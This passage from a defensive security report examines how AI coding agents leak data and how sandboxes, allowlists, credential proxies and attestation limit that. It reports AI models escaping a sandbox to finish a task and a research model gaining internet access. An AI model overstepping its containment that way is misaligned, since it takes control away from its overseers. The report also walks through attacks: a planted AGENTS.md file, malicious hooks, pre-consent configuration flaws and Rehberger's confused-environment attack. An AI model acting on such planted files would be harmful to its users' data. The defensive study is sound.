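A proxy that decrypts requests exposes everything in them, including passwords and customer records, to anyone who controls the proxy. If the proxy keeps full logs, the company has another copy of this data to protect. The company would also have to decide whether to inspect employees' personal traffic on the same computers.

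Some programs don't work with an inspecting proxy because they accept only the real site's certificate. Others need extra configuration before they trust the proxy. In the Docker forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a user asks for help with an agent running in a Docker sandbox. The agent's ordinary web search worked, but an MCP tool for searching Amazon's documentation rejected the proxy's certificate. Turning off inspection for such a tool lets it connect, but the proxy can then no longer check its traffic.

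Somebody has to keep the list of allowed domains current as suppliers move their services, projects add packages and domains expire. When Salesforce began enforcing its list of trusted addresses on September 8, 2025, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or face disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. This puts pressure on administrators to add entries quickly, and an overly broad entry causes no visible problem until someone misuses it.

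PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises against patterns that cover any site with content from the public, and recommends blocking images from a trusted domain unless the agent has to display them. Blocking images narrows what an entry allows without removing the entry. It would have stopped the Superhuman leak through Google Forms, as long as users did not need images from that domain.

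Developers can turn off the restrictions if they find them too troublesome, so Anthropic lets administrators lock the list of allowed domains so that only the organisation's own entries apply. An organisation that does this needs someone who can approve new domains promptly, or employees will look for another way to finish their work.

### Which leaks network control can stop

Egress control is most useful when nobody knows what caused a connection. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (2026) reports that agents running Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models tried to contact invented addresses at Alibaba's cloud service. Nobody outside Alibaba knew why. A rule that blocks unlisted hosts stops such requests whatever their cause, because a model's weights cannot open a connection except through a tool.

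Such rules need testing, because one method the guide's author tried was supposed to cut the agent off from the network but let everything through without any error. The shop could ask its agent to contact a harmless unlisted site, confirm that the request fails, and repeat the test through every tool that can use the network.

Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the agent's own web tools or local MCP servers, so testing only shell commands would miss them. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, and the network filter would not apply to an email tool like postmark-mcp. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* similarly warns that Cowork's web search and page fetching bypass its network controls. Anthropic says users can run the whole Claude Code process, including its tools, inside a container or virtual machine with its own network limits.

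The table applies a stricter allowlist to earlier cases, one that covers every program on the agent's machine but checks only host names.

| Leak | Would the allowlist stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise | Yes | The outside address would not be on the list |
| Secrets taken by the agent-framework malware | Yes, if the list omits the request-inspection service | The malware needed that service to deliver the data |
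| Files taken by mouse5212-super-formatter | Not if the list includes GitHub | The package uploaded them to a GitHub project |
| Emails copied by postmark-mcp | No | The copies used the same email service as the originals |
| Links leaked by Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Not from the agent's machine | Outlook or Teams made the request when the user opened the message |

The allowlist also cannot control data after it reaches an approved recipient. If the shop sends an order number to a hosted delivery tool, the tool's operator can pass it to anyone over a network the shop does not manage. The same is true of the model provider, which must receive the context for the agent to work. Cursor's customers could not have stopped the attacker who copied session records from Fireworks by blocking every unlisted host on their own computers.

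Some leaks never cross the network boundary, so the filter has no connection to block. For example, the debugging log that two contractors can open may stay on the shop's own server.

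## Sandboxes, virtual machines and keeping secrets outside them

A sandbox can limit both which data a program can read and where it can send data, while a network filter limits only where it can send data. Suppose the furniture shop's web developer runs an agent in a sandbox that contains only the website's code. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package cannot read the password for the customer database, because the password is in a file outside the sandbox.

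### What enforces the limits

A program must request access from the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The kernel carries out the request or rejects it. A sandbox makes more of these requests fail, whether they come from a manipulated model, a faulty script or a malicious package.

A permission check examines a command before it runs. By contrast, according to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system enforces the Claude Code sandbox's limits while a command is running, and on every program the command starts. If a harmless-looking command launches a malicious package, the same limits therefore apply to the package.

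Anthropic's guide to secure deployment compares several ways to isolate an agent. An operating-system sandbox applies extra rules to chosen programs. A container gives programs their own view of the files, the network and other running programs. Both use the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let malicious code escape. gVisor reduces this risk by intercepting programs' requests to the kernel and handling most of them itself. A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Anthropic cautions that VMs are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the hypervisor.

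Whoever runs a sandbox or virtual machine has to configure it properly. Companies that use Anthropic's Managed Agents can host the sandboxes themselves. According to Anthropic's *Security model* for this arrangement, the company must harden the sandbox and restrict its network access, and Anthropic does not inspect the software inside.

### Three designs from Anthropic

Anthropic has documented a different type of isolation for each of three products. The last two rows of the table show which data malicious code could read. The network limits determine whether the code could then send that data out.

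| | claude.ai | Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | VM on the user's computer |
| Code inside can read | The session's own files | Almost the whole computer, by default | The folder the user selected and Claude's configuration folder |
| Code inside can write | The session's own files | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The selected folder, depending on its access mode |
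| Where the agent loop runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer, outside the sandbox | At first inside the VM, now outside it on the user's computer |
| Within reach of malicious code inside | Files from that session | Nearly any file the user can open | Files in the shared folders |
| Within reach after an escape | Anthropic's systems and other customers' data | Everything the user can open, with no network filter | The rest of the user's files |

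The chat product claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container, whose files last only for the session. Claude cannot reach the user's disk from the container, so users expose only what they upload or connect. However, Claude also has no lasting workspace and cannot work on a project directly on the user's disk.

Claude Code has to use a developer's own files and programs. Its sandbox uses existing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and restricts writing much more than reading. By default, a command can read files that hold passwords and keys anywhere on the computer, apart from a few blocked folders. In its comparison of the three designs, Anthropic lists the local workspace as the area at risk in Claude Code. That is about right for damage to files, but secrets can also leak from outside the workspace. Developers can reduce this risk with a setting that blocks commands from reading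 the home folder and other places where people keep files.

Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to judge whether a shell command is safe, so the VM contains only the selected folder and Claude's configuration folder. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. These modes limit damage, but none prevents a leak, because all three let code read the files.

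In Cowork's first version, the agent loop also ran inside the VM. If the VM failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the host computer and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the VM still restricts the code that the agent runs. That reasoning holds for shell commands run by a tricked model, but not for a malicious package in the agent program itself, which would now start outside the VM.

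### Why neither limit is enough alone

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to restrict both files and network connections. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has to read some private data to be useful, such as the project it is working on.
2. A program that can read a file and connect to any site can send the file there. With file limits alone, everything inside the sandbox can leak.
3. Network limits apply only to programs inside the sandbox.
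4. Some files determine what runs outside it. Examples are the script that runs whenever a developer opens a command line, and Claude Code's own settings.
5. A program that can change those files can plant code that later runs outside the sandbox, with an unrestricted connection. With network limits alone, malicious code can therefore free itself.

Limits on writing protect the network filter, while limits on reading reduce what there is to steal. If commands can read the whole disk but change only the project, the filter stays intact, but one approved site that accepts uploads may be enough to leak any file on the computer.

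Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to many of the files in step 4, even when they are inside the project folder. Users cannot exempt individual files, but they can turn off the file limits altogether. Anthropic allows this for people who want to control only network connections, but advises it only for software they trust not to widen its own access.

File limits also have to account for links, because a permitted folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic notes that the sandbox has to follow the link before checking the file's location, or it may approve access to a file outside the folder.

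The argument shows that both limits are necessary, but not that they are enough together. In the Cowork case, the VM worked as designed, but the files still leaked through Anthropic's own Files API. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors and other established tools in its products have been reliable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself.

### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Testers in Anthropic's coding study became less careful as they saw more prompts, so developers who see fewer may stay alert for longer. This is a guess, because the two findings come from different groups of people. The 84% figure is also for prompts and doesn't measure leaks.

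The prompts disappear because the sandbox has a mode in which Claude Code approves most sandboxed commands without asking. The user then relies more on the sandbox's limits being set correctly. If a developer has allowed a site too broadly, a command can upload a file to it without a prompt.

The developer also needs to know that the sandbox is running. By default, if a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it. Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox on Windows, unless the developer runs it inside Windows' Linux subsystem. A separate setting makes Claude Code refuse to start in these cases, which is the better choice for a company that relies on the sandbox. A developer can test the limits by asking Claude to create a file in the home folder, which should fail if the sandbox doesn't permit writing there. Typing the command directly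 into Claude Code is not a reliable test, because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

### Keys that never enter the sandbox

An agent often needs a password or key to use another service. If the key is inside the sandbox, anything malicious running there might steal it. Credential brokering avoids this by giving the real key to a program outside the sandbox. That program adds the key to the agent's requests on their way out, so the agent can use the service without ever holding the key.

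Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a VM on Anthropic's servers, works this way with GitHub. Suppose the shop's web developer asks it to correct the opening hours on the website:

1. The developer connects a GitHub account. Anthropic keeps the GitHub credentials encrypted on its servers and never puts them in the VM.
2. Inside the VM, Git has a substitute credential with limited scope.
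3. When Claude uploads the corrected page, Git sends it to a proxy outside the VM, along with the substitute.
4. The proxy verifies the substitute and checks the request. For example, it refuses to delete a branch.
5. The proxy replaces the substitute with the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

Malware like that in the agent-framework releases, which collected logins for code repositories, would find only the substitute login in this VM. But it could still send requests through the proxy until the session ended. The proxy limits GitHub API requests to the projects attached to the session, which protects the developer's other projects but might not stop the malware from altering the shop's website.

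The checks have also changed since the product came out. In November 2025, InfoQ (2025) described a proxy that checked that Git uploaded only to the branch configured for the session. According to Anthropic's current documentation for cloud environments, the proxy does not limit which branches an upload can change, and customers are directed to GitHub's own branch rules. A company that relied on the original description now has to set those rules itself.

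Anthropic offers the same arrangement for other services. The user stores a key as a "network secret" and lists the sites it is for, and a proxy adds the key to requests for those sites after they leave the VM. If the shop stored its delivery firm's key this way, a malicious package in the session could still look up deliveries, as the agent can, but it could not copy the key and keep using it after the session ended.

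Storing a secret also lets sessions in the VM reach the sites listed for it, with a few exceptions, even if the environment's network settings would block them. The shop should therefore list only sites it would be willing to put on an allowlist.

Keys in ordinary environment variables get no such protection, because any command in the session can read them. Developers may still be tempted to put keys there because a setup script may need one to download a private package, and setup scripts run before the proxy is connected, so they cannot use network secrets. Codex's cloud service removes secrets after setup, which keeps the agent from reading them but also prevents it from using services that require them.

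On a developer's own computer, the placeholders in Claude Code's sandbox work in much the same way, but only for credentials the user has listed, since there is no built-in list. If the proxy is not set up to decrypt traffic, the other service receives the placeholder, so the login fails but no secret is exposed. Mistakes are riskier when users specify a pattern to pick out the secret within a file. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can by default read the real file. Anthropic recommends blocking the file entirely if the pattern might miss a secret.

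### How Docker and Cursor handle keys

Docker, which makes widely used container software, also offers sandboxes for coding agents. It handles credentials in a similar way to Anthropic. Docker can store secrets in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords. Some agents, including Claude Code and Codex, support signing in on the host computer, and the resulting token never enters the sandbox.

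Docker also documents ways to weaken this protection. One option sends the real token into the sandbox, which Docker says reduces isolation. If the user has not stored a secret, the proxy can instead read it from the environment variables of the user's command line. Docker's *Credentials* guide recommends stored secrets because those variables are plaintext and visible to other programs running under the same account. A malicious package elsewhere on the computer could therefore take the key without entering the sandbox.

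The local and cloud versions insert some keys differently. On the user's computer, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key in requests to the right site. In the cloud, according to Docker, the proxy adds the key to requests to that site whether or not they contain the placeholder. A program in the cloud sandbox can therefore use the key without first finding the placeholder. This probably makes little practical difference, since the placeholder is in an environment variable that most programs in the sandbox could read.

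Cursor's *Secrets & Network* documentation says its cloud agents' secrets are encrypted in storage and in transit. This protects them from someone who steals a disk or intercepts the traffic. The agent may still be able to read them, because they have to be decrypted before use, so a company comparing products should ask where decryption happens.

### Data inside the sandbox

Programs in the same sandbox can often read the same files. The mouse5212-super-formatter package took files from the folder that Claude's working environment uses for uploads. A container around that environment would not have separated the package from the files, because the package looked for them where Claude's own code would look for them.

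The best protection is to put less data in the sandbox. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, because projects often contain settings files with passwords. It suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs.

Uploading a whole project can send more than the developer expects. Claude Code on the web can take a project directly from a developer's computer. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest passwords or keys, but it still sends the last version committed to Git. On Windows, it sends changes to any file that Git already tracks, whatever its name. A full upload also includes the project's history, which may still contain passwords that someone deleted from the current files.

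Anthropic notes that even when a VM's network access is off, Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's API, and data may leave the VM that way.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file tools follow separate permission rules. If a developer uses the sandbox settings to stop commands from reading a password file, Claude can still open the file with its own reading tool, unless a permission rule forbids that too. The password would then enter the context and be sent to the model provider.

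Local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, and so do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the real desktop, and the user approves each application separately.

Cowork's VM has a similar gap, because local MCP servers run outside it, on the host. Anthropic originally ran them inside the VM, but found that they were hard to audit there, that they broke when the VM changed, and that some needed to reach programs on the host, such as databases. It now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. If the shop used Cowork with a local email tool like postmark-mcp, the program that handled every message would run outside the VM.

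Running all of Claude Code in a container or VM closes that gap, but its login credentials must then be inside too, unless a proxy supplies them. Tools that need a database or another program on the host also need a way to reach it, and each such opening weakens the isolation.

### Exceptions that users can grant

If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may try to run it outside. In the ordinary mode, the user has to approve the second attempt. In auto mode, the classifier reviews it. But if the user has saved a rule that lets the command run without approval, that rule also applies outside the sandbox.

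Such rules are common and often broad. If a rule covers Python, a Python program that fails in the sandbox could run again outside it without a prompt, file limits or a network filter. Anyone who turns on the sandbox should therefore review their old approval rules first, or turn off these retries.

Administrators can turn them off for everyone. They can also prevent a project's own files from loosening the sandbox, which is useful when the project comes from a stranger. But administrators can't lock most of the settings that weaken the sandbox, so developers can still use them on their own computers. One such setting is the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

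Anthropic allows exceptions in Claude Code on the grounds that developers can usually tell what a command does, whereas many Cowork users cannot. Most testers in Anthropic's own coding study approved a clearly dangerous command, which casts some doubt on that reasoning. Cowork's original design avoided the problem because the agent loop ran inside the VM and no program outside it had the authority to exempt a command.

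Models may also get around limits that are still in place. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the containment OpenAI then adopted, which includes training models in offline environments and having its strongest models test the boundaries.

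### What security teams can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When large customers evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor what happened inside it. Anthropic answered that the isolation that keeps Claude's code in the VM also keeps the detection software out. From the host, the VM looks like a single program.

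If a malicious package in Cowork's VM started reading every file in the selected folder, the monitoring software could not tell it apart from the rest of the VM, where Claude may have a good reason to open the same files. On an ordinary computer, the software might notice an unfamiliar program opening hundreds of documents.

Administrators can retrieve logs of Cowork events afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may help a company identify which files could have leaked, but they arrive too late to stop a transfer. Anthropic advises others who build such products to discuss the lack of live monitoring with customers' security teams early, because some companies must show that they can monitor every computer.

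A company that builds its own sandbox can still see some of what happens inside it by routing all traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox and logging the requests there. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to record more than the destination, and it doesn't reveal what a program reads until the program tries to send it.

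## Trusting the environment in which the agent runs

Suppose the furniture shop's web developer downloads a free website template and starts Claude Code in its folder. Before the developer types anything, the agent program has to find its settings, start its tools and choose a server for its requests to the model. If a stranger controls any of these, data can leak even if the model and the sandbox work as intended.

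An agent's execution environment is everything the agent program relies on when it starts. It has five main parts:

- the folder where the agent starts, with all the files in it
- the configuration, part of which belongs to the user and part to the project
- the environment variables
- the model endpoint, which is the address that receives the agent's requests to the model
- the host machine, including its operating system and programs such as the code editor

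The parts of an agent's environment are not well separated from one another. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an editor's extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user. The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace therefore had immediate access to local files.

### The order of events at start-up

A safe start in an unfamiliar folder follows this order:

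1. The developer starts the agent program.
2. The program asks whether the developer trusts the folder.
3. If the answer is yes, the program reads the project's settings.
4. It runs the commands and starts the MCP servers that those settings specify.
5. It sends its first request to the model endpoint.

Claude Code keeps project settings in a file alongside the code, so that everyone on a team gets the same setup. The file can also define hooks, which are commands that run automatically. A team might use a hook to tidy the code after every edit, or to block changes to live systems. But anyone who can change the project's code can also change this file. When a developer opens a stranger's project, the question in step 2 is their only chance to keep the stranger's commands from running.

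Anthropic received several reports of flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, and three of them involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copied a project to review a proposed change. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook from them before asking whether the developer trusted the project, so even a developer who planned to read the code before deciding was not protected.

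Researchers at the security company Check Point found three flaws of this general kind. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) gives the dates, and ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives the severity scores, out of 10. The CVE numbers refer to a public catalogue of software flaws.

| What the project's settings could do | When it happened | Reported | Fixed | Severity |
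|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a command through a hook | After the user accepted the folder, with no further prompt | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 8.7 |
| Start an MCP server (CVE-2025-59536) | Before the user could answer | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 8.7 |
| Send the user's API key to a chosen server (CVE-2026-21852) | Before the user could answer | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | 5.3 |

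Check Point's hook ran only after the researchers had clicked "Yes, proceed", whereas the hook in Anthropic's account ran before the question appeared. Anthropic does not name the people who reported its three cases, so it may be describing a different report. Delaying hooks until the user consents would not fix the problem Check Point found, because that hook already ran after consent. Anthropic instead made the warning clearer. The old warning mentioned running files "with your permission", which led the researchers to expect a separate prompt for each command.

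The second flaw came from a setting that lets teams approve a project's MCP servers in advance, so that new colleagues do not have to. The setting was in the project's own file, so a project could come with its own tools already approved. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval whatever that file contains.

The third flaw involved the model endpoint, the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. A project's settings can change this address through an environment variable. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust question. Whoever ran the server at that address could read the file names, descriptions of recent changes and full API key they contained. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code send nothing until the user accepts the folder.

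This flaw has the lowest score of the three, but it may have been the worst for a team. The first two exposed one developer's computer, while an API key for a shared workspace on Anthropic's platform gives access to all the files stored there, including colleagues' uploads. Anthropic's service did not allow direct downloads of uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu obtained an identical copy of one by having Claude reproduce it. They also note that someone with a stolen key could delete files or run up charges.

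Anthropic says the fixes for its three cases all delayed reading and running any project settings until the user had accepted the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and receiving connections from the same computer with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

That restores the right order, but the protection still depends on the user answering correctly. A developer who has just downloaded a template knows little about it, and the prompt covers the whole folder. Most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a single, clearly dangerous command, so users are unlikely to judge a folder better. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that developers tend to regard configuration files as background information and review them less carefully than code. They recommend reading these files before opening a project and checking every later change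 to them as closely as a change to the program.

The later changes may be the larger problem. The shop's developer accepted the shop's own website folder long ago. If an attacker takes over a colleague's account, or a stranger's useful contribution includes an altered settings file, the new settings arrive in a folder the developer has good reason to trust.

### Hooks that packages leave behind

A package can put a hook on a developer's computer without any change to the shared project. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes five malicious packages whose names were close to those of real packages, two of which were Microsoft's. Two accounts published the five within an hour. All five contained the same hidden program, which ran during installation. They also contained a Claude Code settings file with a hook to run the program again at the start of every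 session.

SafeDep concludes that the program collected environment variables, files from the home folder and data from Git. Its published evidence is mainly text fragments visible in the compressed program, which are weaker evidence than a recording of what the program sent. SafeDep does not report how many people installed the packages.

It is also unclear how often the hook ran. SafeDep writes that it would run in every session in the affected project, but SafeDep's instructions for finding the settings file point to the installed package's folder. Claude Code reads the settings of the project where it starts, which is normally a different folder. The hook would then run only if someone started a session in the package's folder or copied the file into the project, a possibility SafeDep mentions.

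If the file did reach the project, uninstalling the package would not remove the hook. SafeDep advises affected developers to check that the hook is gone, replace every credential the machine could reach and look for past connections to the attacker's server. Turning off install scripts, which stops many malicious packages, would have prevented the first run but not a later one through the hook.

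The developer wrongly trusted the packages' publisher. Claude Code's trust prompt could not correct that mistake, because it concerns the folder, which was the developer's own. Once the hook was in the project, the agent program could not distinguish it from one the developer had written. Such hooks are not suspicious in themselves, since their normal uses include preparing a workspace, loading credentials and checking tool versions, according to the security company Tenable.

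Two related worms, programs that spread copies of themselves, reached projects more directly in 2026. OpenSourceMalware found that one of them, Mini Shai-Hulud, went through every repository a victim's GitHub account could reach. It wrote files that run automatically, including a Claude Code hook, into as many as 50 branches of each. Because the worm was using the victim's account, a colleague who later opened one of these projects would have been trusting the victim. Tenable reports that this worm and a variant called Miasma also searched the victim's home folder for coding agents' settings files.

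SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven configuration files that Miasma used to start the same program. They belonged to Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, the editor VS Code and three package managers. Turning off hooks in Claude Code would have closed only one of these seven routes. Other programs ran commands from a project's files before agents did, and some do so when a developer merely opens a folder or installs its packages.

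### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also read plain-text instruction files at start-up. These files usually explain how to build and test a project. Codex and several other agents use a file called AGENTS.md. Claude Code has its own format, but KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that since September Claude Code also reads AGENTS.md if its own file is missing. The agent adds the file's contents to the model's context, and the model treats them as directions for the work.

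In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file, an AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer that looked like ordinary engineering notes. It contained an instruction to install a package already known to be malicious. The company, which sells monitoring for agents, stopped a coding agent from installing the package. No code ran, so there is no evidence that this customer lost any data.

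Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security suggests a route that relies on normal behaviour. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder under any name, and an agent that starts in this folder reads the file. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved a test file without a confirmation prompt, though they showed a notification. Brave showed a prompt first. The tests show that the route exists, but not that an attacker used it in this case.

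Forever Security then tested the idea on two agents. With Codex, the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. It also changed Codex's settings for the whole computer, so its effects would have continued in later sessions in any folder. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that tried to redirect the agent's traffic to their own server. It exposed a login token in about half of the tests. Because the two files had different aims, the results don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other.

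The company's figures on the risk's prevalence are harder to use. It reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. On the same page, it says that half of the companies it measured had employees who use these agents at all. Both can be true only if nearly every company with agents has someone who starts one in Downloads, so one of the statements may be loosely worded. David and KIberblick caution that nobody outside the company has checked its numbers.

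Here the user and the agent program wrongly trusted the Downloads folder. People trust a project folder because they know who puts files in it, but any website they visit can put files in Downloads. Approving the folder once does not help, because new files can arrive afterwards.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That is true of the model, but agent programs could hold back a downloaded instruction file until the user approves it, as operating systems already do with downloaded programs. Until they do, David advises users to start agents only in folders they control and to read instruction files as carefully as code.

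### Rehberger's report

In both previous cases, a file contained hostile content that the agent program or the model acted on. The case Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 is harder to classify. He asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a web page. In most of his attempts, a stranger's code was running on the computer by the end of the session.

The site led Claude to download some files, including a program. Claude rightly refused to run the program and wrote its own code to read the other files. That code was harmless as written, but it ran in the folder that now held the attacker's files, so it loaded one of them in place of a standard component of the programming language.

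The Next Web concluded that a model with tools "will follow what it reads". Willison (2026) at first also treated the report as a prompt injection, but corrected himself three days later after a reader pointed out that the model had not followed any hostile instruction. He now calls it a confused environment attack. The distinction matters when choosing defences, because a scanner that looks for instructions in web pages would have found none, and training a model to ignore such instructions would not have helped.

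The website was wrongly trusted, although nobody decided to trust it. Its files were treated as local files because they were in the working folder, and the programming language gave them priority over its own components. This behaviour is decades old. A person who unpacked the same files and wrote the same code could have made the same mistake, but would probably have worked more slowly and handled fewer files from strangers.

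Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and each version succeeded three or four times (60% to 80%). With so few runs, the true success rate of a version that succeeded four times could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Rehberger calls the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. He had the code open the calculator to show that it could run, which leaked no data. But code with the user's access could have read the user's files, and sending them out would have been a leak through code.

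Auto mode did not reliably stop the attack, because each step looked reasonable on its own. In a few runs, Claude detected the hostile program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode's classifier blocked the command. According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security.

Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping home folders and credentials out of their reach, and Willison agrees. With these measures, the attacker's file would still have loaded, but its code would have had little to read and few places to send it. Labels on files might also help. Flowsh should have marked the running code as untrusted once it opened the attacker's file, and held any later attempt to send out private data.

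### Gateways between the agent and the model

Unlike the files discussed so far, even a harmless model endpoint receives the whole conversation. Many companies connect their agents to model providers through a gateway, also called a router, which is a program or service that passes requests on to one or more providers. A gateway makes it easier to switch models, divide costs between departments and keep records.

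A gateway decrypts each request before passing it on, as an inspecting proxy does, so it can read the system prompt, the history and every tool output in plain text. If the agent sends the full history each time, as Codex does, a single request late in a session exposes the whole session up to that point. Donenfeld and Vanunu discovered the API key flaw by placing an ordinary traffic-inspection program in a similar position, between Claude Code and Anthropic.

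A gateway can read requests and also alter the model's replies. The agent program receives a tool call as text and usually has no way to check that the model wrote it. If someone has tampered with the gateway, the program may carry out a call that the model never made. Under this report's definitions, this would be a leak through code, because the model did not decide to make the call. The call would still appear in the transcript as the model's, so an investigator might waste days looking for an injected instruction.

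Fixed rules that run on the company's own computer, such as one that allows replies only to the customer who wrote, still apply to a forged call. A check that relies on a second model is less dependable if its requests pass through the same gateway.

An honest intermediary can also leak data, as happened when someone used Fireworks's access key to steal Cursor's old session records. The developers whose work was in those records had chosen Cursor, and many may never have heard of Fireworks. A company that uses a gateway should therefore ask which other firms receive its requests, what each stores and for how long.

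The company must also ensure that its agents use the gateway it chose. It can set the endpoint in settings that a project cannot override, where the product allows this, and permit network connections only to that address. The network rule must cover the agent program itself. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not do this. A company with one assistant and one model could avoid involving a gateway as an extra party by connecting directly to the provider.

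### Confidential computing and attestation

Whoever runs a server can normally read whatever it processes, even inside an ordinary virtual machine. The virtual machine protects the host from the code inside it, but an administrator or intruder who controls the hypervisor can still read the machine's memory. Customers of a model provider or hosted gateway therefore have to rely on contracts and the supplier's internal rules to protect their data.

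Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect a program from its host. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. Intel and AMD build this into server processors. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, which need similar protection. Nvidia has offered it since its H100 chip.

Suppose the shop wants to send Mrs Lind's email to a model on a rented server. Encrypted memory is of little use if the shop cannot tell what is running inside it, because the host could start a virtual machine with software that copies every conversation. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement from the hardware about which software the machine has loaded.

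**Measuring the software.** As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each component before running it, and combines the hashes in order. If *cᵢ* is the *i*-th component, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values, then

*mᵢ* = H(*mᵢ₋₁* ‖ H(*cᵢ*)), starting from *m₀* = 0.

The final value *mₙ* is called the measurement. It depends on every component and on their order, so changing one byte of any component changes the measurement.

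**Signing the measurement.** The shop's program sends the server a random number *r*. The virtual machine creates a public key and a private key, and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory. The processor then signs a report containing *mₙ*, *r* and the public key. It uses a signing key that the chip maker can vouch for and that the server's administrators should not be able to extract.

**Checking before sending.** The shop's program checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that *r* is the random number it just sent, and that *mₙ* is on its list of approved measurements. Checking *r* prevents the server from reusing an old report. If all three checks pass, the program encrypts the email with the public key from the report. Only the software inside the measured machine can decrypt it.

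The last check requires the most work. Without it, the shop would know only that some software was running on a genuine processor. A measurement is a long number, and the shop cannot tell from it what the software does, so someone has to publish the software, review it, and show that building it produces the same number.

*Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a working Apple system for AI requests that need a larger model than the user's Apple device can run. Apple records measurements of its server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and it publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. Apple also designed the servers to keep no user data after they reply, and left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in and inspect a server.

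Unlike a confidential virtual machine on rented hardware, the system uses Apple's own chips and server design, but the device makes much the same check before it releases data. Users still have to trust Apple, because Apple also writes the software on the device that carries out the check.

### From "attested" to "safe"

An attestation report is evidence only that a machine with a certain signing key loaded software with a certain measurement. A supplier that advertises its service as attested encourages customers to conclude that their data is safe there, but in several of the cases described so far, data would have leaked even with a valid report.

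If the shop had built its server on the afternoon when PyPI was serving the malicious agent-framework releases, the measurement would have included the malware. The shop would have added that measurement to its approved list, and every later check would have passed. Attestation only detects differences from the approved software, so it cannot detect a fault that was already there when the software was approved, whether malicious or accidental.

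Most systems measure software at start-up, so files that arrive later do not change the result. In Rehberger's demonstration, the attacker's file arrived during the session, so the operating system, Claude Code and the programming language could all have been genuine and correctly measured. Some systems can also measure each program as it loads, but an agent continually writes and runs new code, and nobody could approve each new measurement in advance.

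Attested software can still receive malicious input. A server could run exactly the model the shop had chosen, and that model could still follow a stranger's instructions in Mrs Lind's forwarded email. Encrypted memory would protect her record from the server's administrators, but the shop's own email tool could still send it to the stranger. An AGENTS.md file carries the same risk because it is also input to the model, even if the program that reads it has been carefully measured.

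An attestation report identifies the software a machine runs, but it doesn't show what happens to data after it leaves that machine. For example, a gateway's published software might write each conversation to a log outside its encrypted memory, and the report would still correctly identify that software. Customers need to know what the software stores, and they can learn this only by reading its code or asking someone who has.

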